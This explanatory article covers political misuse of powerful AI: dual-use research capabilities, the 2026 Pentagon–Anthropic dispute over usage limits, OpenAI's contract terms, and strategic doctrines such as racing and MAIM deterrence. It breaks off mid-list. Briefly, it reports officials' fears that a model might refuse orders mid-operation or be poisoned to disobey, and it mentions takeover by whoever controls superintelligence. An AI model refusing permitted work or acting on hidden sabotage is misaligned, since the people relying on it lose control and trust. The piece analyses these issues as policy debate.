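# Political misuse of a powerful AI to win wars or manipulate markets, and how such capabilities could be governed

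## Why an AI that finds cures could also serve war and finance

Political misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when a government or its officials use an AI to commit aggression, coerce other states, or profit unfairly. AI systems that escape human control and criminals who get hold of an AI are separate problems.

The basic concern is that whoever owns a general problem-solver decides which problems it works on. Several companies want to build an AI that does original research, and they expect new medicines to be among its main benefits. A government in control of that AI could ask it how a tumour escapes a drug, but could also ask the same system how a neighbour's air defences might fail, or how to profit from a currency crisis that the government was about to cause. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what automated research might do to society, predicts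 that the same acceleration of science will bring both longer healthy lives and new weapons. Its list of dangers includes "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence", where superintelligence means AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking.

### Narrow tools and general ones

A dual-use capability serves both civilian ends, such as finding drugs, and harmful or military ones. The idea is older than AI, and nuclear physics, which produced power stations as well as bombs, is one example. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) groups AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, but notes that AI, unlike specialised tools, reaches into finance, healthcare and defence alike.

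Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, a doctoral thesis on how the US military buys AI, argues that commercial firms pay for most AI and aim it at civilian uses, whereas security needs and public funds drove other military technologies. The US Department of Defense therefore has less need to invent a military AI from nothing and can try to buy what the firms already make.

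How far the dual use extends depends on the kind of AI. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts proteins' three-dimensional shapes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, AlphaFold's strength comes from training on one narrow dataset that scientists collected over decades. A government with sole control of AlphaFold might use it to do some harm within biology, but could not use it to plan an invasion or trade bonds.

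By contrast, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) takes instructions in ordinary language on almost any subject, writes computer programs and operates other software. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) draws the same contrast in laboratory work. AlphaFold solved one famous problem, while newer "agents" (AI programs that carry out a task in many steps, using tools as they go) take on analysis and coordination across a laboratory's daily work.

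A general model can also run specialized tools. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app that gives Claude, the company's family of models, access to the software researchers most commonly use. Whoever owns the general model therefore also gains much of the specialist ability.

### One drug project, taken apart

*Democratizing Drug Discovery with an Orchestrated, Knowledge-Driven Multi-Agent Team* (2025) presents a system that can start from a plain request such as "I want to discover drugs for Diabetes." A coordinating agent splits the request among three others. The first searches a network of known biological facts for a target, usually a protein that a drug might act on. The second designs molecules to fit the target. The third models how a body would absorb and clear each molecule, and whether the molecule would be toxic.

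Much of the early work is reading. The agents in *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) search patents for similar molecules, collect potency measurements from several databases and flag conflicts. The system in *Robin* (2025) handled more of the steps. It read the background research, proposed a way to treat an eye disease, planned experiments, analysed the results and revised its hypotheses. It arrived at ripasudil, which was already in clinical use, as the survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) points out.

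Chemical analysis can require coding. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude received a laboratory instrument's raw output in a format the manufacturer had never documented. Claude worked out how the file encoded its data, checked its reading against the instrument's own totals for all 2,664 scans, and measured the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. People who look for weaknesses in other people's software also routinely work out undocumented formats.

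The same report has the best example of planning and optimisation. Anthropic asked Claude to design small proteins that would bind tightly to 15 target proteins, with 30 designs for each target in each run. The company supplied a long prompt, access to papers and the internet, and up to 12,500 hours on high-end chips for the 48-hour runs that covered many targets. After that, its staff gave no scientific guidance. Claude chose where on each target to attach, ran several specialist protein models to generate candidates, improved them over repeated cycles and screened them for several properties at once. Each design had to be new, stay dissolved and bind to its target, and cells had to be able to produce it.

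Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs and confirmed 354 binders, with at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. None of the 90 designs for the remaining target, a difficult bacterial protein, worked. Success rates ranged from about 23% to 35% depending on the set-up, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. The results should be read with some caution because Anthropic chose the targets and wrote the account. Anthropic also concedes that proteins of this type are not a standard form of drug and that tight binding is only a first step towards one.

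The last skill, modelling how people will respond, is needed late in a drug project, when someone has to guess which patients will join a trial and which will stop taking the pills. The table lists all five skills alongside three other jobs.

| Skill | Drug project | Cyber campaign | Logistics plan | Trading strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the literature | Find targets and conflicting measurements | Study manuals and known flaws of the software in use | Study ports, roads and stock reports | Study company accounts and central-bank statements |
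| Writing code | Decode instrument files, run protein models | Write tools that find and exploit flaws | Simulate the supply network | Build and test trading programs |
| Planning over weeks | Order the rounds of design and testing | Move from first entry to the final target | Send supplies ahead of the troops | Build up a holding gradually |
| Optimising under constraints | Binding and solubility within a compute budget | Most access for the least risk of detection | Most deliveries with limited trucks and fuel | Highest return within a limit on losses |
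| Modelling how people respond | Who joins a trial and who drops out | Who opens a forged message | Where an enemy will strike the convoys | How other traders react to an order |

The capabilities in all five rows carry over to war and finance, but not necessarily at the same strength. A model that designs proteins well may still be a mediocre trader. The case for transfer is weakest in the bottom row, because most of the modelling in drug discovery concerns bodies, and a good model of how the liver clears a molecule is little help in predicting how a frightened investor behaves.

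Each job also requires more than skill. Claude's protein work depended on papers, chips and laboratories that other people provided. A cyber campaign needs intelligence about the target, a logistics plan needs the army's own stock lists, and a trading strategy needs capital and benefits greatly from advance knowledge of official decisions. Governments tend to have all of these, while a criminal with the same model would mostly lack them. This is a large part of the reason to treat the state as a separate case.

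### What counts as misuse

The gravest form of political misuse is aggressive or unlawful war, in which the AI helps a state plan or carry out an attack it has no right to make, or fight a justified war by unlawful means, such as attacking civilians.

A state can coerce others without fighting. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. The holder might get what it wanted by letting the other government know the weapon existed.

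An economic attack does its damage through money, as when a state tries to break a rival's currency, banks or leading firms. Officials may also enrich themselves, which need not harm another country. For example, shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after Anthropic announced a biological finding in September 2026, according to Scripps News. Nothing suggests that anyone abused the news, but a person who knew of it a day early could have sold first. An official with access to a government's own research AI might often have such early knowledge.

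People will disagree about how to classify many cases, partly because a use can be lawful and still look like misuse. Governments write their own laws and interpret them in secret when security is at stake, so an official's assurance that a use is legal may do little to convince people abroad that it is legitimate. A state investment fund that uses a very good AI to pick shares may break no rules, but the traders on the other side of its deals may still call its advantage unfair.

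Defence causes even more trouble, because defensive tools can also make it easier to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues' list of possible "superweapons" includes a missile shield good enough to remove an adversary's ability to strike back. Its builders could truthfully call it defensive, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that this would not reassure a rival, because a nuclear state with a reliable shield could attack first without fear of retaliation. Software presents the same problem on a smaller scale, since an agency that searches its own networks for flaws will also find flaws in everyone else's copies of the same programs.

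A use of AI is therefore misuse if its purpose is aggression, coercion or unfair gain, not simply because it is military. Hendrycks and colleagues regard AI-enabled weapons as increasingly essential to a state's strength, and a country under attack would have good reason to agree. But it is hard for outsiders to see what a use is for, and governments can easily redescribe its purpose.

### Who is involved

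The same government may host the company that builds the AI, regulate it, buy its products and be the most likely to misuse them. Officials are a separate concern because their interests can differ from those of the state they serve, most clearly where money is involved.

AI developers, which train the models and at least initially decide what customers may do with them, already supply the military. Research & Development World reports that in November 2024 Anthropic joined with Palantir, a software contractor, and the cloud provider AWS to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies on classified systems. Bowne's surveys and interviews, which predate that deal, suggest that AI firms saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer and that contracting rules deterred them more than any reluctance to work with it.

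Rival states see all this only from outside and have to guess at its purposes. Market supervisors, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, police fraud and manipulation, usually by private traders and firms. It is less clear what they can do when the trader is a government, perhaps their own.

### How near such an AI is

The most discussed and most disputed evidence from 2026 is Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which in September claimed a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, some 950 agents searched DNA data for 21 hours, found over 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. A repeating pattern beside one of them resembled that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system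 behind modern gene editing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and nobody yet knows what the system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then told CNN, in a report that Scripps News carries, that his unpublished research contained "essentially the same finding" and that he had shared drafts of it with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that his team had been sharing its work with the model. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of taking his work, but thinks it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction mattered more than talk of autonomy suggests. Anthropic says that it did not train the model on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New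 Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that it used his work.

The dispute matters a great deal for scientific credit but less for political misuse, because a government would also have experts to point the AI in a promising direction. Mathematics has moved faster than biology, and several of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open decades ago are now solved each month. Anthropic attributes the difference to how quickly people can check an answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that this unevenness will last, with rapid gains in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation and slower ones in drug development, where human trials are hard to speed up. If that is right, the owner of such an AI might have better intrusion software and trading programs well before it had many cures. At the UN Security Council that September, Anthropic's chief executive,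 Dario Amodei, cited the enzyme as a "preliminary" finding with possible uses in gene therapy and, as TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka Claude, DNA'yı değiştiren yeni enzim sisteminin keşfine katkı sağladı* reports, proposed a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

### Five disputed questions

Views on who should hold such an AI, and under what limits, depend largely on five questions. The first is whether anyone can supply the medical use without the military and financial ones. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an attempt at a similar separation, in which a model may look for software flaws but not write programs that exploit them. The second is whether such an AI would win wars, or even give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The third is whether it could manipulate markets for a state through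 deception or artificial trading, or would only trade on better analysis than everyone else's. The fourth is who could restrain a government at home, when the courts, legislature and supervisors that might do so belong to the same state. The fifth is whether states can bind themselves and each other when no authority stands above them and outsiders would find it hard to check a promise about software.

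## Should the government or the developer decide how the AI is used?

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disagreed over this question. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's usage policy, which limits by contract what customers may do with its model, and wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. OpenAI then signed its own contract with the Pentagon and has since worked out a position between the two.

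Only a small share of uses is in dispute. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei estimates that his company accepts 98 or 99% of the uses the military wants. The argument is about who makes the final decision on the rest.

### All lawful uses for an elected government

In a January memorandum on AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also ordered them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

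Emil Michael, the under secretary for the Pentagon's research and technology, defends this on democratic grounds. In his account, Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies turn them into detailed rules, and everyone else complies, so a company that adds its own rules is making policy without a mandate. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) quotes him telling reporters, "That is not democratic." The Daily Wire's *Pentagon Moves To Blacklist AI Company In Escalating National Security Clash* reports that Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. The argument has force even for people who like Anthropic's two exceptions, because the next company may choose different ones. A supplier with large sales in a foreign country might forbid the use of its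 model against that country, and American voters could not remove its board.

Exceptions also pose a practical difficulty. Michael told Pirate Wires that he put one scenario after another to Anthropic, and that the company insisted on deciding for itself about anything outside its terms. He answered that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people might need.

Commanders must also know that a tool will work when they order its use. After the raid in January 2026 that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic describes the inquiry as routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). Michael, a senior Pentagon official, began to imagine that Claude might go down or refuse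 a request during the next operation, with troops in the field. Claude was then the only model approved for classified systems, so the military had no replacement. He also feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed or disobeyed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court accepted a version of this worry in September.

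This argument would hold even if all of Anthropic's limits were wise, because a soldier who depends on the software is in the same danger whether a good rule or a bug stops it working. Michael wants several suppliers on identical terms. President Trump went further in June and directed agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

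Pentagon officials say the law already sets the limits that matter. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military has "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and does not want weapons that operate without human involvement. Hegseth told a senator, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Michael accepts that the military needs guardrails but wants them "tuned for military applications".

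His best examples concern defence. A swarm of drones may reach a base faster than a person can react, and he asked, as The Republic reports, who could object to a laser that shoots drones down by itself while soldiers sleep. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* traces part of the dispute to a debate about Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system that would put American weapons in space. A ban on all weapons without a human operator might rule out systems few people would want to forbid.

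The last argument for letting the government decide is competition with other states. Hegseth's memorandum describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and he wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release. He writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. If rival states accept no limits from their own developers, limits set by American developers restrain only the United States.

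### Keeping the model replaceable

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose a design to address the worry about dependence. They take no side on Anthropic's exceptions. They are concerned that a supplier can shape what a military is able to do without giving an order, and even without bad intent. The supplier can build refusals into the model, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw it, or hide its workings so that the user cannot tell why an answer is missing. Over time, staff may also adapt their expectations to what the product allows.

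"Decision sovereignty", in their definition, is a state's ability to keep authority over six things:

- which kinds of AI output may inform which actions
- how the system divides tasks among models, fallbacks and human reviewers
- which version of a model runs, and when it changes
- when the system refuses a request or passes it upwards
- the records, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision
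- final approval of any action

The state would own the software around the models. Each request would enter with a label showing where its data came from, and one or more commercial models would analyse it. The state's software would convert their answers to a common format, check them against the military's rules and send them to a human reviewer. Only an authorised person could act on a recommendation. Because the later steps would use only the common format, the military could replace one company's model with another's without rebuilding the rest. As a test for procurement, Wei and Shu propose asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

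The paper reports no experiment, so nobody yet knows how well such a swap would work under pressure. The one real case suggests that it is slow. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, and the Pentagon kept using it in the war with Iran in the meantime. Amodei says officers told him that losing the model would set them back six to twelve months or longer, although he has an interest in saying so. Outside software also cannot remove a refusal that a developer has trained into the model. It can only send the question to a different model, which helps little if all the leading developers train in the same refusals.

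Still, the design weakens the case for forcing any one company to comply. If a military can replace a model easily, it loses little when one supplier refuses.

### A government that changes the law or acts in secret

Wei and Shu treat the state as a single actor with a right to decide how the AI is used. Their six powers seem less reassuring when the state is likely to misuse the AI, because the officials who might misuse it would also control its records and what it refuses to do.

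The phrase "all lawful uses" has a similar weakness, since a government has a large say in what is lawful. Some of the rules Michael relies on are not statutes. The requirement that commanders keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" comes from a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, points out in a letter to Hegseth (Warren (2026)) that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. In his June memorandum, Trump told Hegseth to issue an updated directive on the subject, and Hegseth had already set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The new directive might be stricter than the old one, but a rule the Pentagon can rewrite is not an outside limit on the Pentagon.

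*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the January memorandum, argues that allowing "any lawful use" moves responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government, even though the memorandum treats the government's testing and contracting checks as obstacles to remove.

Secrecy makes this harder to correct. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks. Two months later, Warren complained that it had given Congress no details of the terms except that they allow all "lawful operational use", and asked for the full wording. The White House describes a chain of command running from the people through their elected president to the soldier, but voters can hardly hold anyone in that chain to account for uses they never hear about.

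Elected officials also disagree with each other. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee for defence spending, defended Anthropic's two exceptions as "commonsense policies" in Coons (2026), *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*. Michael's argument from democracy supports obeying Congress, but Congress has not said whether it wants to allow the Pentagon these two uses.

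A defender of the Pentagon can reply that a company's veto is a poor way to address these problems. Congress can pass a law on autonomous weapons when a majority wants one, and it can demand to see the contracts. Until then, an elected government at least has to answer to voters at the next election, while a company does not. The developer may also know little about what its model does on a classified network.

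The reply works well for ordinary secrecy and for laws that change slowly, but not if a government uses the AI to weaken the elections, courts or legislature that would otherwise correct it, because the remedy then depends on the institutions under attack. It also does little for people abroad. Voters may support an aggressive war, and a country's own law may permit it to coerce its neighbours, who cannot vote in its elections.

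### A developer's right to refuse

Anthropic concedes more to the Pentagon than their dispute might suggest. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that the Department "makes military decisions" and says that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. When Amodei wrote it in February 2026, the military was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. Anthropic also told Hegseth in its reply that, to the best of its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

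Amodei calls the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and thinks fully autonomous ones may become necessary if adversaries build them. But he considers today's models too unpredictable for this, because they might shoot a civilian or a soldier on their own side. A developer that has watched its model fail in testing is well placed to know this. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make such weapons more reliable, but Amodei says officials were not interested unless they could do whatever they wanted from the start.

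Amodei and Michael mean different things by reliability. Michael wants a model that does what the commander orders, while Amodei wants one that does not kill the wrong people. A model that never refused an order could meet Michael's standard and still kill the wrong people.

Better models would weaken this objection, but not Amodei's other one, about oversight. In a CBS News interview, he imagines ten million drones controlled by one person or a small group. An ordinary army depends on many people who are expected to use common sense, and some of them may refuse an outrageous order. A leader with an obedient drone army would not need their consent. This seems the more important worry for political misuse, and it grows as the weapons improve.

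The argument about surveillance rests on a gap in the law. Private firms collect records of where Americans go, what they read online and whom they associate with, and the government can buy many of these records without a warrant. Each record is fairly harmless alone. Combining them for a whole population used to take too much labour to be worthwhile, but AI can do it automatically. Amodei told CBS News that the practice "actually isn't illegal" but "was just never useful before the era of AI". He thinks that neither Congress nor the judges who interpret the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches have kept up with the technology.

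Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggests that the dispute could depend on how each side defines "surveillance" and "autonomous". This may explain how Parnell can call mass surveillance illegal while Amodei says that some of it is legal. The Pentagon offered compromise wording, but Amodei says it included phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate", which would have left the decision with the Pentagon.

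The need to compete with rivals does little to support the Pentagon's case on surveillance. As Amodei points out, spying on Americans does nothing to help the United States keep up with its adversaries. He admits that the argument is stronger for autonomous weapons.

Amodei's remaining argument is that a private company may decline a sale, and the customer may go elsewhere. He says he would have respected a decision to end the contract, and he offered to keep Claude available while the military moved to another supplier. Hegseth instead declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. According to CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), a federal judge later found this to be unlawful retaliation, while granting that the military has wide latitude in choosing suppliers. Wiblin, who defends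 the company, likewise objects less to the loss of the contract than to the precedent of a government dictating how private firms operate.

Anthropic is free to refuse a use, but its refusal may not prevent that use, because the Pentagon had eight other companies under contract by May and could ask them instead.

### A company with bad judgement or bad motives

A CBS News interviewer asked Amodei why Americans should trust the head of a private company over their government, and noted that Boeing doesn't tell the military what to do with its aircraft. Amodei answered that generals understand aircraft, which have existed for a long time, whereas the computation that goes into AI models doubles every four months. This is a good reason to listen to a developer about what its model can do reliably, but a weaker reason to let the developer decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow,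 because that is not a technical question.

Michael himself accepts part of the point about expertise. In June he said that developers have a responsibility to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). But he was talking about what companies release to the world, not what they sell to his department.

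A developer's interests may also lead it to make bad decisions. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, and it raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Shareholders might one day press it to drop its exceptions. Another company might refuse to serve a government it dislikes, or quietly help one it likes in return for favourable regulation.

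Even the extent of Anthropic's limits is disputed. In a November CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that the company's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Breaking Defense found bans of that kind in Anthropic's usage policies, yet Amodei says he asked the Pentagon for only two exceptions. These accounts may refer to different documents, the general policy and the terms offered to the military, and a commander would want to know which one applied.

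The best reply is that declining to sell is a much smaller power than commanding an army. If a company refuses foolishly, the state loses one supplier, while a government that misuses an unrestricted AI could do far greater harm. This holds only if the state can buy from competing developers. When Claude was the only model on classified systems, a refusal by Anthropic came close to the veto that Hegseth described. The reply also doesn't cover the more likely failing of a bad company, which is to refuse too little. A firm that cares only about revenue has the same right to refuse as Anthropic but will not use it.

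Amodei agrees that the arrangement is "not tenable" in the long term and wants Congress to take over. He thinks the issues are few enough that the law needs to catch up "only once". This seems optimistic, because his two exceptions would not stop officials from planning an aggressive war with Claude's help, as long as humans chose the targets, and do not address officials who use an AI to profit from market-moving decisions before announcing them.

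### OpenAI's position between the two

Michael and Amodei would both let Congress decide, but they differ on what should happen until it does. Michael treats uses that the law doesn't address as permitted, while Amodei thinks a developer may fill the gap for the time being. OpenAI would fill it by agreement with the government. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that the company's role is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

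The principles that OpenAI published with that statement in July 2026 say that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves, but that giving it to any government risks concentrating power. OpenAI thinks accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. In the meantime, its contract with the Pentagon rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. It has also promised public oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits, and plans to test tools that help them examine the records behind AI-assisted decisions, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026).

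OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the contract permits use for "all lawful purposes" but adds restrictions. The model runs only in the cloud, on servers where OpenAI can apply its own filters, and not on devices such as drones. OpenAI staff with security clearances help run it. In March the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including through commercially bought data, the gap Amodei had complained about. OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so a later government could not widen its permission by loosening them. If a court read the contract that way, it would handle a change in the law better than either of the other positions.

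The July principles are more permissive than the short list of bans suggests. OpenAI does not exclude offensive operations, because people can describe the same operation as offensive or defensive. It does not exclude targeting either, though it promises closer scrutiny. "Appropriate human judgment" requires people to decide in advance what type of target the system may engage, where, for how long and under what constraints, but not to approve each action. Michael's drone-defence laser would probably be allowed, and an attacking swarm that hunted one type of vehicle in a fixed area for an hour might be too. The principles rule out help with war crimes and with evading legal oversight, but they do not mention aggressive war or official profiteering.

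Critics can object that OpenAI has mostly restated existing law. Its contract forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so that clause forbids nothing where no such rule exists. Ma reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned from OpenAI a week after the deal and said the lines on surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got".

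OpenAI says its protection does not rest on the contract's wording alone, because it can also watch how the military uses the model, update its filters and end the contract if the government breaks the terms. These powers may be hard to use. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that its view of highly sensitive work may be limited. A new filter that blocks a military request would closely resemble the unapproved modification that Trump told agencies to prevent in his June memorandum, and ending the contract would cause the sudden loss of access that Michael fears. In a serious dispute, OpenAI would have to either block the use, as Anthropic did, or give way, and outsiders have not yet seen which it would choose.

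Legislation would relieve OpenAI of that choice, but the company has been vague about what it wants. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still raised the question of which military uses OpenAI wants Congress to regulate. "Informing" may also be a less modest role than it sounds. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* notes that AI companies are putting millions into lobbying through super PACs, American campaign groups with no spending limit. A company that helps choose legislators has more influence over their decisions than one that only advises them.

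## Should one state lead, should rivals deter each other, or should no one build it?

The Pentagon, Anthropic and OpenAI all assume that the United States should have the most capable AI, and they argue about the terms. Foreign governments have good reason to question that assumption. Even if the United States used its AI with perfect restraint at home, that would not protect them from one that could win a war or crash a currency, and Americans would have the same worry about a Chinese AI under Chinese law.

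Some writers want democracies to build such an AI first and use their lead. Others expect rivals to stop each other by threatening sabotage, and still others want a worldwide ban. Sceptics doubt that any AI will give a state that much power.

### Democracies should get there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that once AI can do AI research, progress is no longer limited by the speed of human experts, and the leader's better AI helps it build the next one sooner. A small lead could then grow very large. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert views on advanced AI, he writes that "mere months" might separate AI at roughly human level from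 AI well beyond it.

Aschenbrenner expects better AI to lead to better weapons, including superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He thinks these would give a decisive advantage even against a nuclear power.

If Aschenbrenner is right, some state will end up with this power, and he would much rather it were the United States and its allies. A "healthy lead" would give them a margin of error, since a country only weeks ahead would risk losing its lead if it stopped to fix a dangerous system. It would also strengthen their bargaining position. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting rules against the spread of superintelligence. He expects China to accept because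 it would have no better option.

Under this plan, China would have to trust a guarantee from a state that could break it with almost no consequences. A rival that expects to lose also has a strong reason to act before the result is clear. Aschenbrenner recognizes this second danger and hopes that an early enough offer would prevent last-ditch attacks on Western projects.

Aschenbrenner also expects the state to take over from the companies. In his own summary, published by Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. That would give the AI directly to the actor with the most power to misuse it. He runs an investment firm focused on AGI, which is a reason to treat his forecasts with some caution but doesn't show that they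 are wrong.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei says he thinks powerful AI could defeat most diseases within five to ten years, and that he wants a coalition of democracies, which he calls an "entente", to have it first. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* identifies the two kinds of leverage the coalition would have, which are "robust military superiority" and a readiness to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei hopes the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the upper hand democracies had when the Soviet Union fell.

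The plan uses cures partly to persuade governments to join the coalition. A government that stayed out would go without the medicines and face a stronger army. Amodei presents this as an inducement, but a poor country with a sick population might reasonably call it coercion.

### Amodei's limits on democracies

In January 2026, Amodei still wanted democracies to lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and says that if one country's military owned it and no other country had anything similar, the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice. He opposes selling chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. China is several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips, and he expects the critical period to fall within those years.

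But he puts democracies second on his list of possible abusers, below the Chinese Communist Party and above AI companies such as his own. He worries that a drone army controlled by a few people, or AI tools more generally, might let a government get round the safeguards that normally stop its army and intelligence services from turning on the population. He thinks some of these safeguards are already eroding. So he would arm democracies "carefully and within limits", and compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it.

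His rule is to use AI for national defence in every way except those "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He therefore rejects mass surveillance at home and mass propaganda entirely. He is less strict about fully autonomous weapons and about AI that advises leaders on strategy, a "virtual Bismarck", because democracies may need both to defend themselves. He wants both closely scrutinised, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

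These limits protect a democracy's own citizens more than they protect foreigners. Amodei wants an international taboo on the worst abuses and would treat some offensive uses of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity, but he also wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Neither his two firm lines nor his two exceptions for the Pentagon would stop a democracy from planning an aggressive war.

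A writer in Current Affairs attacks this part of Amodei's view, accusing him of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and of handing a terrible power to the military of a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. Amodei could answer that if some state is going to lead, an elected government is easier to restrain than the Chinese Communist Party. This is probably true, but it is less reassuring if the lead itself weakens the restraints. Amadori and colleagues point out that whoever controls a superintelligence might be able to ignore political checks or carry out a "snap coup".

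Other critics think the plan creates the danger it is meant to counter. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical views. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival encourages governments to treat it as one. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argues that governments failed to remove several threats to humanity in the twentieth century because they tended to treat them as threats to the nation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, calls the race between the United States and China largely a Western fiction, promoted by companies that gain from it. He thinks the real race is between companies, most of them American.

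This was easier to believe in 2025 than it is now. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (June 2026) described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. Talk of a race may well have helped start the second one, but a government with a real competitor can't end the competition by describing it differently.

### Rivals should deter each other

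Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a lead in AI could be overwhelming but conclude that rivals would never allow it. They consider a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, in which the United States gathers chips and top researchers in a desert compound. They argue that satellites would spot the site, many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and China would not wait for the result.

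Their reasoning is about the rival's choices. If the leading state loses control of its AI, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dictate terms. The rival does badly by waiting in either case, so it has a reason to interfere while it can. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The rival can escalate in five steps:

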